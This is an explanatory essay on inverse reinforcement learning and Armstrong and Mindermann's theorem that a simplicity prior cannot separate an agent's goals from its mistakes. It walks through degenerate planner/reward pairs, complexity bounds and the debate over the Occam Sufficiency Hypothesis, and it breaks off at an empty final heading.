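Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the corresponding result for *entropy-regularized* agents. Such an agent gets a bonus for acting unpredictably, so it takes every action sometimes and better actions more often. If λ is the size of the bonus and π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, the reward functions that yield π are those of the form

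R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)],

where v can assign any number to each state. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, and so n numbers remain free. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper, extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, with the further qualification that behavior reveals nothing about the rewards of combinations that never occur.

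Setting v to zero and λ to 1 leaves R = log π, a reward function for an agent that wants to take each action as often as it already does. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that this function explains the behavior as well as the true reward function does. For agents that act partly at random, log π is a counterpart of R_π, which rewards an agent for following its own policy.

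Observing the agent in a second environment can often show which reward function it has. If someone serves the diner food that never fills him, he will go on eating under R but have no reason to under R′. Cao and colleagues proved that observing the same agent with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not different enough if one can shape the reward function differently in each and get the same result in both.

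Economists usually assume the reward of one action in each state. In John Rust's model of when to replace a bus engine, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost the model specifies in advance. The choice probabilities show how much better or worse every other action is than this one. The assumed reward then fixes the value of each state, and the remaining rewards follow. Kang calls this a normalization and not a restriction, since it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. But if the assumed reward is wrong, the method recovers a shaped version of the true reward function, which fits all the present choices but may predict the wrong ones after the environment changes.

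All these remedies require the observer to know how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe ignorance of the planner as a further kind of ambiguity, which may remain even if the observer sees the agent in more environments. If we treat the environment as part of the state, the agent's behavior across all environments is one large policy, and Theorem 1 applies to it. A guest who walks to the cake however the host arranges the tables may want the cake, or he may want the wine and have a planner that takes him to the cake every time.

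In practice, researchers assume the planner. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey work on this problem in economics and machine learning, and find that both fields infer preferences by assuming that people maximize expected reward. This can work very well. In the largest published application they know of, researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to make recommendations that improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Travelers are mostly competent at getting where they want to go, so the assumption probably causes little error there. It causes more when people are bad at the task, which is also when they would most like a machine to help.

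### Learning from imperfect demonstrators

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove results about agents that make mistakes. Each adds an assumption about what the mistakes are like.

The most common model of behavior is *noisy rationality*, in which an agent takes better actions more often, as in the model that Cao and colleagues studied. Under this model, random slips cause no trouble, but repeated mistakes in the same direction lead to wrong inferences. Suppose the woman eats on 90% of the evenings when she is full, although she would rather leave. With λ = 1, and ignoring later consequences, the model infers that eating scores log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points, more than leaving. Watching her for another year would make this estimate more precise but no more correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that a wrong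 model of behavior still implies a well-defined reward function, but that function need not be the agent's own.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relaxes the assumption somewhat by letting an expert depart from its true reward function, as long as some nearby reward function explains its behavior. The learned reward then carries over to new environments about as well as the expert's own behavior would, except for a bias that "no amount of demonstrations" can remove. Misjudging how noisy the expert is doesn't add to this bias, because it only rescales the reward. But the assumption already implies that the expert's mistakes are small, and the proofs don't cover agents whose behavior never varies. The theory therefore doesn't apply to a woman who always eats when full, because her behavior never varies and she may also be making too large a mistake.

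*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses no probabilistic model of mistakes. Someone instead declares an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's total reward falls short of the best possible total. The method keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

In the dinner table example, the limit determines which of the 16 reward functions the observer can rule out. Over one hungry evening and one full evening, the woman loses 2 points for each state in which leaving scores higher than eating. If the observer sets the limit at 0, nine reward functions remain possible, and the intended one is not among them. With a limit of 2, the intended one and 14 others remain, and the observer rules out only the one under which she wants to leave in both states. With a limit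 of 4, all 16 remain.

Kim and colleagues show that adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of remaining reward functions but never enlarge it. The set certainly shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time in situations the others never visited and her declared limit is low enough. Under a further condition on how well the demonstrators cover the alternatives, the remaining reward functions come close to those that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which the error of standard methods based on noise or rankings stays fixed while the error of their own method becomes arbitrarily small.

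These advances assume that the declared limits are true, meaning that none of them excludes the reward functions the method is meant to find. Someone has to know roughly how irrational each demonstrator is, which is part of what an observer of the woman at dinner was trying to find out. The constant reward function also remains a candidate, so the method needs extra rules to avoid choosing it.

Mistaken beliefs cause a similar problem. A traveler who avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed looks like someone who dislikes it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints when the model leaves out relevant parts of the state.

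An agent's behavior can be hard to predict without knowing its beliefs, even when the agent is rational and the observer knows its goal. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an AI system chooses the action it believes is best, that the observer can see the rewards it obtains, and that the system correctly predicts the results of its decisions in the environment where it is observed. In one of their examples, a medical system chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure influences. Suppose doctors start using it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different models of the disease fit everything the system has done so far, but they favor opposite treatments for the new patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, the advantage the system sees in one treatment over the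 other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so its past behavior narrows the range but doesn't settle which treatment it will choose.

To avoid such specific assumptions about an agent's mistakes and beliefs, an observer could try the more general assumption that simpler explanations are more probable. This is the usual way around a no-free-lunch theorem.

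## Why does preferring simpler explanations not help?

A simplicity prior gets around most no-free-lunch theorems, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that it cannot single out an agent's goal. Some absurd explanations of a policy are always among the simplest, because adding a few lines to a program for the policy turns it into one of them.

### How simplicity gets around other no-free-lunch theorems

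*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) discusses the no-free-lunch theorem for classification, the task of labeling new cases after seeing some correctly labeled ones. If there are two labels and every way of assigning them is equally probable, every algorithm gets half of the new cases wrong on average, because the old cases carry no information about the new ones. Under this assumption, even if the sky has been blue every day for 1,000 years, it is as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

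Under a simplicity prior, the past carries information about the future. The program for "blue every day" is shorter than the program for "blue for the first 365,242 days, then green", because the second has to include the number. A number of that size usually takes about 19 bits, so a prior proportional to 2^(−K) makes the first hypothesis roughly 500,000 times as probable. Both hypotheses fit the record so far but predict different colors for tomorrow, and the prior favors the sensible prediction, blue.

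The guaranteed benefit of a simplicity prior can be small. Lattimore and Hutter proved that some algorithm does better than chance under such a prior, but called this result "extremely weak". In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) studied the search for a function's highest value. They found that some search methods beat others under a simplicity prior, but no computable method does much better than random search.

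In practice simplicity helps much more than this. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, point out that almost all possible datasets are incompressible, while real ones compress well. They found that neural networks also lean toward simple patterns, even when their weights are random. They use a bound that shows how this helps. If a rule has complexity K and makes errors at rate e on n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

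e + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 100,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a rule of 1,000 bits does at most 5.9 percentage points worse on new examples than on old ones. For a rule of 100,000 bits, the limit is 59 points, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful.

All these results concern cases the learner hasn't seen. They would help an observer who had watched the woman at dinner on some evenings and wanted to predict what she would do on the others. But Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows her complete policy and only has to split it into a planner and a reward function.

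### Three degenerate pairs

A *degenerate pair* is a compatible pair that anyone can build mechanically from the policy, without any insight into the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann use three, which they make from two reward functions and two planners:

- The zero reward function, written 0, scores every action 0 in every state.
- The reward function R_π scores an action 1 if the policy π would take it and 0 otherwise.
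- The *indifferent planner* p_π returns π for every reward function.
- The *greedy planner* p_g takes the action with the highest score in the current state, without looking ahead. In symbols, p_g(R)(s) = argmax_a R(s, a).

They also define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p gives the same policy for a reward function as p gives for its negative. The *anti-greedy planner* −p_g therefore takes the action with the lowest score.

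The woman's policy is to eat when hungry and to eat when full. The three degenerate pairs for it are:

| Pair | Hungry: eat | Hungry: leave | Full: eat | Full: leave | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Eats in both states, whatever the scores |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest score |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score |

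Each row yields "eat, eat". In the first, she wants nothing and eats anyway. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds. In the third, she wants to avoid everything she does and always fails.

The same check works for any policy:

1. p_π(0) = π, because p_π returns π whatever the reward function is.
2. p_g(R_π) = π, because in each state the policy's own action scores 1 and all others score 0.
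3. −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(−(−R_π)) = p_g(R_π) = π, by the definition of a negative planner.

The second pair looks absurd once we consider a complete policy, which covers her whole life. If she misreads a timetable and misses her train, R_π awards a point for missing it, as it does for every word she misspells and every name she forgets. With only two states, the pair doesn't look absurd, because it is the revealed-preference account, on which she wants to go on eating.

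A machine that tried to help her would do badly with any of the three. Under the zero reward function, all its possible actions would be equally good. Under R_π, it would do what she would have done, so she would still miss the train. Under −R_π, it would do anything except what she would have done, even when she was right.

### Six basic operations

To show that these pairs are simple, Armstrong and Mindermann break their construction into six *basic operations*:

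| Operation | Starts from | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | a planner p | the pair (p, 0) |
| f₂ | a reward function R | the pair (p_g, R) |
| f₃ | a pair (p, R) | the policy p(R) |
| f₄ | a pair (p, R) | the pair (−p, −R) |
| f₅ | a policy π | the indifferent planner p_π |
| f₆ | a policy π | the reward function R_π |

They argue that any reasonable programming language can express each of these in a short program. In Python, if `pi` is the policy, `lambda R: pi` fully defines the indifferent planner, and `lambda s, a: int(pi(s) == a)` fully defines R_π. The greedy planner needs only a loop over the actions that keeps the best one so far.

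Chaining the operations gives three longer ones, F₁ to F₃. Together with f₄, which gets the second name F₄, they make up the set F. The symbol ∘ means that the operation on the right comes first:

- F₁ = f₁ ∘ f₅ ∘ f₃ turns any compatible pair into (p_π, 0).
- F₂ = f₂ ∘ f₆ ∘ f₃ turns it into (p_g, R_π).
- F₃ = f₄ ∘ f₂ ∘ f₆ ∘ f₃ turns it into (−p_g, −R_π).
- F₄ = f₄ reverses the signs of the planner and the reward function.

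The first three all begin with f₃, which works out the policy from the pair. They then discard the original planner and reward function and build a degenerate pair from the policy alone.

The *F-complexity* of a language L is the most that any of these four operations can add to the complexity of any pair:

max over (p, R) and F_i in F of K_L(F_i(p, R)) − K_L(p, R).

A language is *c-reasonable* if its F-complexity is at most c bits. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if this holds for some c that seems intuitively low enough.

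Ordinary languages have a limit of this kind because the shortest program for any pair can be extended with instructions that apply F₁ to its output, which gives a program for (p_π, 0). The added instructions are the same for every pair, so they lengthen the program by a fixed amount, however complicated the agent is. The definition excludes rigged languages, such as one in which the intended pair has a one-bit name and every other pair has an enormously long one. In that language, F₁ would turn a one-bit pair into an enormous one. This does not settle whether there is a principled reason to reject such a language.

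### The degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any

Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 7 says that, in a c-reasonable language, each of the three degenerate pairs is within c bits of the simplest compatible pair. The proof is short:

1. Let (p\*, R\*) be the simplest pair compatible with π. Since it is compatible, p\*(R\*) = π.
2. Applying F₁ to it therefore gives (p_π, 0). In a c-reasonable language this adds at most c bits, so K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p\*, R\*) + c.
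3. The pair (p_π, 0) is itself compatible with π, so it cannot be simpler than the simplest compatible pair. Hence K(p\*, R\*) ≤ K(p_π, 0).
4. The same steps with F₂ and F₃ give the same limits for (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π).

Suppose the simplest compatible pair takes 1,000,000 bits and c is 500. Then each degenerate pair takes between 1,000,000 and 1,000,500 bits. The proof doesn't require knowing which pair is simplest.

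A prior proportional to 2^(−K) can favor the intended pair over a degenerate one by at most 2^c to 1. That factor could be large, and one of the NIPS (2018) reviewers objected that the constant in an earlier draft might be large. The prior favors the degenerate pairs only if the intended pair is more complex than they are, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for separately but do not prove.

The proof works because running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function produces the agent's policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy, and the degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than it.

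In most of science, the counterpart of a degenerate pair is a lookup table, which lists the data without explaining it. Lattimore and Hutter note that it is easy to construct one for any experiment. Preferring simpler explanations rules out the table, because a law that generates the same data is usually much shorter. But a degenerate pair can use the shortest program that generates the agent's actions instead of listing them.

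Suppose a psychologist discovered that the woman's eating follows from a taste for sugar and a habit of clearing her plate, and this discovery cut 1,000 bits from the shortest known description of her policy. The shortest known descriptions of the degenerate pairs would shrink by the same amount, because a program for R_π could use the theory to predict what she will do and award a point for doing it. Discoveries that make her behavior easier to describe therefore give the intended pair no advantage over the degenerate ones.

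Turning all her mistakes into goals makes the goals more complicated, but it makes the planner correspondingly simpler. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong describes the complexity as shifting between the two parts. It is all in the planner for (p_π, 0) and all in the reward function for (p_g, R_π), and the total hardly changes.

Many other compatible pairs are nearly as simple as the three degenerate ones. The indifferent planner p_π is compatible with every reward function, and the complexity of (p_π, R) is at most about K(π) + K(R). Suppose R awards a point for leaving, in every state, and takes 50 bits to describe. Then the pair (p_π, R), in which the woman always wants to leave but always eats, is within about 50 bits, plus a constant, of the simplest compatible pair. The same is true of any other goal that takes 50 bits to describe, including goals that have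 nothing to do with food. Among pairs with the indifferent planner, a simplicity prior therefore ranks goals much as it did before anyone watched her eat.

### The opposite goal is about as simple as the real one

Even if the intended pair turned out to be the simplest of all, its opposite would be close behind. The *sign-flipped pair* of (p, R) is (−p, −R). It gives the same behavior, because −p(−R) = p(R), but attributes the opposite goal. For the woman at dinner, the two pairs look like this:

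| Pair | Hungry: eat | Hungry: leave | Full: eat | Full: leave | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | When hungry, eats unless leaving scores higher; when full, always eats |
| Sign-flipped | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | When hungry, eats unless leaving scores lower; when full, always eats |

In the second account, she wants to go without food when she is hungry and to keep eating once she is full. She eats when she is hungry, which is what she wants least. Once she is full, she gets what she wants only by accident, because she would keep eating no matter what she wanted.

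A pair and its sign-flipped version differ in complexity by at most c bits (Proposition 8). Applying F₄ to (p, R) gives (−p, −R), so (−p, −R) is at most c bits more complex than (p, R). Applying F₄ again restores (p, R), so the same bound holds in the other direction. The proof uses only F₄, which adds little more than two minus signs. Unlike the case against the intended pair as a whole, it does not depend on how complex human biases are.

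A small difference in complexity would still matter a great deal to a machine that maximized expected reward. Suppose it had narrowed the candidates down to these two pairs, and gave the intended one probability q. The reward it would expect from a policy σ is

q V_R^σ + (1 − q) V_{−R}^σ = (2q − 1) V_R^σ,

because reversing the sign of every score reverses the total. If q is exactly 1/2, every policy has an expected reward of 0 and the machine has no reason to choose one over another. If the intended pair is one bit simpler, q is 2/3 and the machine does what is best for her. If the sign-flipped pair is one bit simpler, q is 1/3 and the machine does what is worst for her. So everything would depend on which of the two happens to be shorter in the chosen language, and this has nothing to do with what she wants.

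### Penalizing slow programs

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. That might seem to explain why R_π does so well, because its definition is short but inefficient to run. To score one action, a program for R_π has to run the policy and compare its output with that action. To choose among 1,000 actions, the greedy planner scores each one and so runs the policy 1,000 times, when once would be enough.

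In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that penalize running time. The first comes from Leonid Levin. As *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) defines it, the complexity Kt of a string is the smallest possible sum of a program's length and the logarithm of the number of steps it takes to output the string. For a planner and a reward function, Armstrong and Mindermann use

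Kt(p, R) = min [ l(α_p) + l(α_R) + log t(α_p(α_R)) ],

where α_p and α_R are programs for the planner and the reward function, l is a program's length, and t is the time it takes to run the first program on the second. The other measure, KT, adds the running time itself and not its logarithm. Running a program for 1,000 times as many steps adds about 10 bits to Kt. Under KT, going from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000 adds 999,000.

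By Proposition 10, the result about degenerate pairs still holds under both measures, though two of the three pairs need an extra condition. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof. The easy case is (p_π, 0). The indifferent planner does not use the reward function, so it takes about as long to run as the policy, and a program for the zero reward function is very short. The pair is therefore about as complex as the policy alone. No compatible pair can be much less complex, since running its planner on its reward function also computes the policy.

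For (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π), Armstrong and Mindermann assume that a planner may read the source code of the reward function and not just ask it for scores. They then get rid of the waste as follows:

1. Write the program for R_π in a standard form, as a wrapper around the program for the policy. The wrapper takes a state and an action, runs the policy on the state, and returns 1 if the result matches the action and 0 if it doesn't.
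2. Write a greedy planner that first checks whether the code it receives has this form.
3. If it does, the planner takes the policy out of the wrapper and runs it once.
4. If it doesn't, the planner compares the scores of all the actions as usual.

This planner returns the same policies as the ordinary greedy planner, but on R_π it takes only slightly longer than the policy itself. The trick changes the setup, since a planner was originally a function of rewards and not of the code that computes them, but the argument depends little on the trick. Under Kt, even the wasteful version adds only the logarithm of the number of actions, or about 10 bits for 1,000 actions. And (p_π, 0) survives under both measures without the trick, which is enough to show that penalizing running time doesn't eliminate every absurd explanation.

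The proposition doesn't cover sign-flipped pairs. Reversing the score each time the planner calls the reward function should add little to Kt, because even doubling the running time would add only one bit. KT counts every extra step in full, so the increase could be larger for a planner that calls the function many times, unless it can read the code and cancel the two minus signs.

### Limiting the planner or the reward function

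Another proposal, which Armstrong and Mindermann reject, is to penalize the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function. If only the reward function has to be simple, (p_π, 0) passes, because no reward function is simpler than one that is always zero. If only the planner has to be simple, (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π) pass, because taking the highest or lowest score is about as simple as a planner can be.

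People have also suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes all three degenerate pairs, since each puts nearly all its complexity into one part. Armstrong and Mindermann object that most such suggestions come from a desire to escape the theorem rather than from an understanding of planners and rewards. They also suggest, without proving it, that other degenerate pairs would meet the requirement.

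Armstrong and Mindermann's example uses a simple rule to divide the states into two sets. In one set the agent has the zero reward function and the indifferent planner, and in the other it has R_π and the greedy planner. For the woman at dinner, suppose the rule separates full from hungry. Her reward is then 1 for eating when hungry and 0 for everything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest reward when she is hungry and always picks eating when she is full. On this interpretation, which sounds sensible, she eats from hunger at first and from habit afterward. But the rule could just as well separate odd minutes from even ones, so that she wants nothing during odd minutes, and during even minutes she wants to do exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that such a pair may not be the simplest that meets the requirement, but they see no reason to think a reasonable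 pair would be any simpler.

A more direct counterexample is (p_π, R_π). In this account, the woman wants to do exactly what she does, but would do the same thing no matter what she wanted. A short program can compute the policy from either part, or either part from the policy, so both parts are about as complex as the policy and as each other. The whole pair takes only a little more than K(π) bits, because a single program can compute the policy once and use it for both parts. The requirement therefore provably fails when K measures the complexity of the pair as a whole.

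A defender of the requirement could measure the two parts separately and add the results, as Kt and KT do. This would count the policy twice in the pair (p_π, R_π). Dividing the states would avoid the double counting only if the agent's behavior in one set had little in common with its behavior in the other, which is rarely true of people. With this measure, the failure of the requirement is only suggested, not proven.

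### Requiring the agent to be good at something

One reader of Armstrong's post suggested another way to exclude the absurd pairs, which was to require a simple reward function and a planner that is good at obtaining the reward. This excludes all three degenerate pairs. The indifferent planner isn't trying to obtain anything, the anti-greedy planner is as bad as possible at obtaining its reward, and R_π is as complicated as the policy. But the reader admitted that the method tends to find simple subgoals that are useful for many purposes instead of what the agent really wants. Another participant asked what would happen if, for reasons nobody yet understands, people's actions were making the future worse than random actions would. A machine that assumed people were good at getting what they want would conclude that they wanted the worse future.

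Another reader thought that a single ordinary action would be enough. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich. He could have stabbed himself instead, and −R_π implies that he wanted to. Armstrong replied that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. The reader answered that one test rejects a large class of bad reward functions at once, and that further tests would reject more. He is probably right, but each test relies on someone already knowing what the person wanted. The sandwich counts against −R_π only because we assume he didn't want to be stabbed. Both proposals add an assumption about what people want or how well they pursue it, which a simplicity prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

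### Does the result apply to machine learning in practice?

Nobody computes Kolmogorov complexity when training a neural network. In practice, people use *regularization*, a range of methods for discouraging a model from becoming more complicated than the data require. When Shah reposted Armstrong's argument, he cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every form of regularization, though he thought it suggested that they would fail too. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise say only that similar tricks seem possible for many other measures. This seems a reasonable guess, since the tricks require little more than a measure that lets one explanation reuse a program from another. A neural network of fixed design may not be able to do that easily. R_π might be much harder for it to represent than a rough but sensible goal, in which case the network's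 design would partly act as an assumption about what people want.

More recent work has mostly looked for additional information. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) cite the result as showing that simplicity is not enough in general. They train a network on examples of behavior paired with the rewards behind them, and it learns to infer rewards directly from behavior, without a model of how people plan. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. The method requires new behavior to come from the same distribution as the training examples. To apply it to the woman at dinner, an engineer would need examples of people who eat when they are full, each labeled with what the person wanted.

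## Is the intended account really more complex than the degenerate ones?

The intended account is probably more complex, but the proofs so far don't show it. They place the degenerate pairs within c bits of the simplest compatible pair, so the intended pair might still be the simplest, in which case Occam's razor would pick the right goal. *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), a differently titled version of their paper, therefore adds Conjecture 9, that the intended pair is more than c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

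Armstrong and Mindermann offer three informal arguments for the conjecture rather than a proof, because the intended pair is whatever matches human judgment about goals and mistakes, and nobody has a formal definition of that judgment. If somebody had one, a computer could search for the pair that fits that judgment best, and the original problem would be more or less solved.

### Why the intended pair might need extra bits

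One argument that the intended pair is more complex is that human error is intricate. In an experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods. Armstrong and Mindermann ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, which people are more susceptible to it, and how strong it is in a single person. The intended pair implies answers to all such questions, not just that anchoring exists, because anyone who has the pair can compute the person's regret in every state. The degenerate pairs give trivial answers. Under (p_π, 0) and (p_g, R_π) her regret is always zero, and under (−p_g, −R_π) she loses exactly one point at every step.

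Suppose the woman at dinner would pay $20 for a box of chocolates if her number ended in 88, and $12 if it ended in 11. Her policy contains both bids. The intended pair also contains what the chocolates are worth to her, perhaps $14, so it implies that the first bid is $6 too high and the second $2 too low.

People rarely notice how much knowledge such judgments require. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that abilities people find easy, such as social skills, are often very hard to program. Armstrong later added that people understand one another through a theory of mind they can't switch off, so dividing behavior into goals and mistakes will always feel simple to them.

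But a human policy is also very complex, so the intended pair is more complex than the degenerate ones only if it contains information the policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does, because people who see the same behavior divide it differently. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same acts. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which answers to Allais's problem were rational, the participants disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Even the order of the questions can affect what people say about their own values. A particular way of dividing someone's behavior therefore contains information about the judge's culture, personality and recent history. Armstrong and Mindermann don't let the woman decide which of her acts were mistakes because she might have answered differently on another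 day.

Their remaining argument is that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple recipe that turns behavior into goals and biases. They call this indicative but not a proof. It seems the weakest of the three arguments, because most of those people were not looking for a short program, and one could go undiscovered for a very long time since no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

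### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that these arguments make the wrong comparison, because what matters is how complex the intended pair is relative to the shortest program for the policy. He asked readers to consider the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, according to which the intended pair happens to be the shortest way to generate the policy.

If the hypothesis is true, the shortest program for the woman's policy runs her intended planner on her intended reward function. The degenerate pairs are built from the policy, so the shortest programs for them contain the intended pair plus a few instructions for converting it into a degenerate one. A search that tried programs in order of length would find the intended pair before any degenerate pair, which is consistent with Proposition 7.

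Kokotajlo claimed only that the three arguments fail to count against the hypothesis, which he didn't himself believe. A human brain is a huge, messy network that acts in a very varied world, so any program for its policy will be long, and the intended pair could be very complex and still be the shortest. He also thought it was a fallacy to infer that the intended pair is more complex than the policy because it contains more information.

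In a simple arithmetic example, a friend computes 8^1,000,000, which has 903,090 digits. Someone who knew every digit still couldn't tell whether the friend had raised 8 to the power 1,000,000 or 2 to the power 3,000,000. The pair (8, 1,000,000) therefore contains information that can't be recovered from the number. But the pair is close to the shortest description of the number, so including this information adds almost nothing to the description's length.

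The search for a recipe has been long, but Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists haven't finished their search either, and many people still trust that the simplest theory that fits all the data would be the true one. He added that the laws of nature produce the history of the universe from its initial conditions, much as a planner produces a policy from a reward function, so physics has degenerate theories too. In one of them, the universe begins as an empty void, and the only law is that the whole of history then happens. That theory is about as simple as the shortest program for the history. It also implies that posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have done no harm, because the same history follows from any initial conditions. Kokotajlo thought that if the argument against simplicity worked for goals, it would also show that simplicity can't identify the laws of physics,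 which few philosophers of science would accept.

Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict what happens, including what would happen in circumstances that never arise. For someone observing the woman, the equivalent task is finding her policy. A physicist who could predict the result of every possible experiment would be finished, but an observer who could predict the woman's every action would still have to choose a planner and a reward function. This reply seems right, since the launch-code theory fails by wrongly predicting what would have happened, while every compatible pair correctly predicts what she would have done. The analogy therefore doesn't show that the argument proves too much, though Kokotajlo's criticism of the three supports doesn't depend on the analogy.

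### Does information about bias cost extra?

Armstrong defended the conjecture with an analogy to compressed files. One file unzips into a picture, and another unzips into the same picture plus a second, elaborate one. The file with both pictures must be larger if the elaborate picture is at least partly independent of the shared one. The shared picture stands for the policy, and the elaborate one stands for all the facts about where the person errs and by how much. A degenerate pair is like the smaller file, and the intended pair is like the larger one.

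Kokotajlo objected that this assumes what Armstrong needed to show. The second file is larger only if the facts about bias don't follow from the policy in some simple way. Under Kokotajlo's hypothesis they do, because someone with the shortest program for the policy could find the intended pair inside it and compute the biases from that pair. Armstrong conceded that a simple construction might exist, but said the claim needed support and that the failure to find such a construction was evidence against it.

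By then they had more or less agreed that the dispute would be settled by the number of bits it takes to get from the policy to the intended pair. Armstrong suggested a way to count them. Let A be the shortest program that outputs the policy, and B the shortest that outputs both the policy and the facts about bias. B is then one entry in the list of all programs no longer than B that output the policy. If the list has n entries, it takes about log₂(n) bits to pick out B, or about 20 bits for a list of a million. If B is hardly longer than A, the list is short, and specifying the facts about bias takes very few extra bits.

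The chocolates example shows that the intended pair could need many extra bits or only a few. Suppose there are 200 goods, and recording what each is worth to the woman takes 5 bits, enough for any whole number of dollars from 0 to 31. If these values follow no rule, the intended pair needs 1,000 bits that the policy doesn't supply. But her policy also includes what she would bid if nobody had mentioned a number. If those bids equal her true values, one sentence identifying them as her values recovers all 200, and the pair needs only the extra bits to encode that sentence. The sentence is a normative assumption, since nothing in her behavior marks the unprompted bids as the ones that count, but a simplicity prior penalizes it only for its length.

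So the variation in people's judgments shows that there are many ways to divide the same behavior and that choosing among them takes some bits, but not that it takes many. A short instruction could settle thousands of cases at once, such as to accept whatever the woman would say about each of her acts after a week of reflection, with the questions in alphabetical order. She might answer differently on other occasions, but the instruction picks out one, and her answers on that occasion are already part of her policy.

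*Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a later restatement of the case, argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy, and that normative assumptions have to supply the difference. But it adds that an AI system that already understood human concepts might need only a simple reference to them. The assumptions would then still have to add information, but not necessarily much.

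### Is there a reward function in there to find?

The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis is partly a claim about how people work. One commenter on Kokotajlo's argument would be "astonished" to learn that people act to maximize some reward in their heads. The commenter thought physics was different, and that if a simple physical theory can answer questions about what would have happened, that is probably because the world really does run on simple laws that stay the same whatever state it starts in.

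This is a serious difficulty for the hypothesis. If nothing in the woman's brain corresponds to a reward function, we have no particular reason to expect the shortest program for her policy to contain one. It might simulate her neurons or use a concept that psychologists haven't thought of yet. The intended pair would then be a description that people find useful, and a program would need additional instructions to produce it. Armstrong seems to have held a view like this. He regarded the division into planner and reward function as a stance that an observer takes to satisfy someone's preferences, not as a natural fact about the world.

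The commenter also argued that if N ways of dividing the behavior are about as complex as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is roughly 1/N, which is close to zero when N is large. Kokotajlo replied that Occam's razor doesn't pick at random. Any good theory has countless variants that add some pointless twist, and these don't stop people from finding the original, because each is a little longer. That reply is fair if the intended pair is the original and its rivals are the variants, but that is the hypothesis in question, so it can't be used as support.

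Kokotajlo had doubts too. He expected better theories of the brain to explain behavior with many components that don't divide into a planner and a reward function. People would have to debate which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should try to surpass, and he thought these debates might depend on subjective or philosophical questions. He also described a program that generates his own policy without modeling him. It simulates a simple universe until intelligent beings there write out the policy, then copies what they wrote. The program could be very short but would take an extremely long time to run, so he suspected that a prior that penalizes running time would suit finite minds better. That penalty doesn't rule out the pair (p_π, 0) either, as Armstrong reminded him. Kokotajlo answered that the intended pair might still be the simplest once running time counts.

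He did find a case where simplicity seems to give the right answer. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor, but gives little, gives it conspicuously, and gives it to ineffective charities. Perhaps he wants to help them and has a separate excuse for each of these failings. Or perhaps he wants other people, and himself, to believe that he cares. The second account is much simpler, and many people would accept it for that reason. But people already take both accounts seriously. A third account, that he wants to give exactly those sums to exactly those charities and to do everything else he does, fits equally well. The example gives no reason to think that simplicity would eliminate it.

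### What the constant does to the odds

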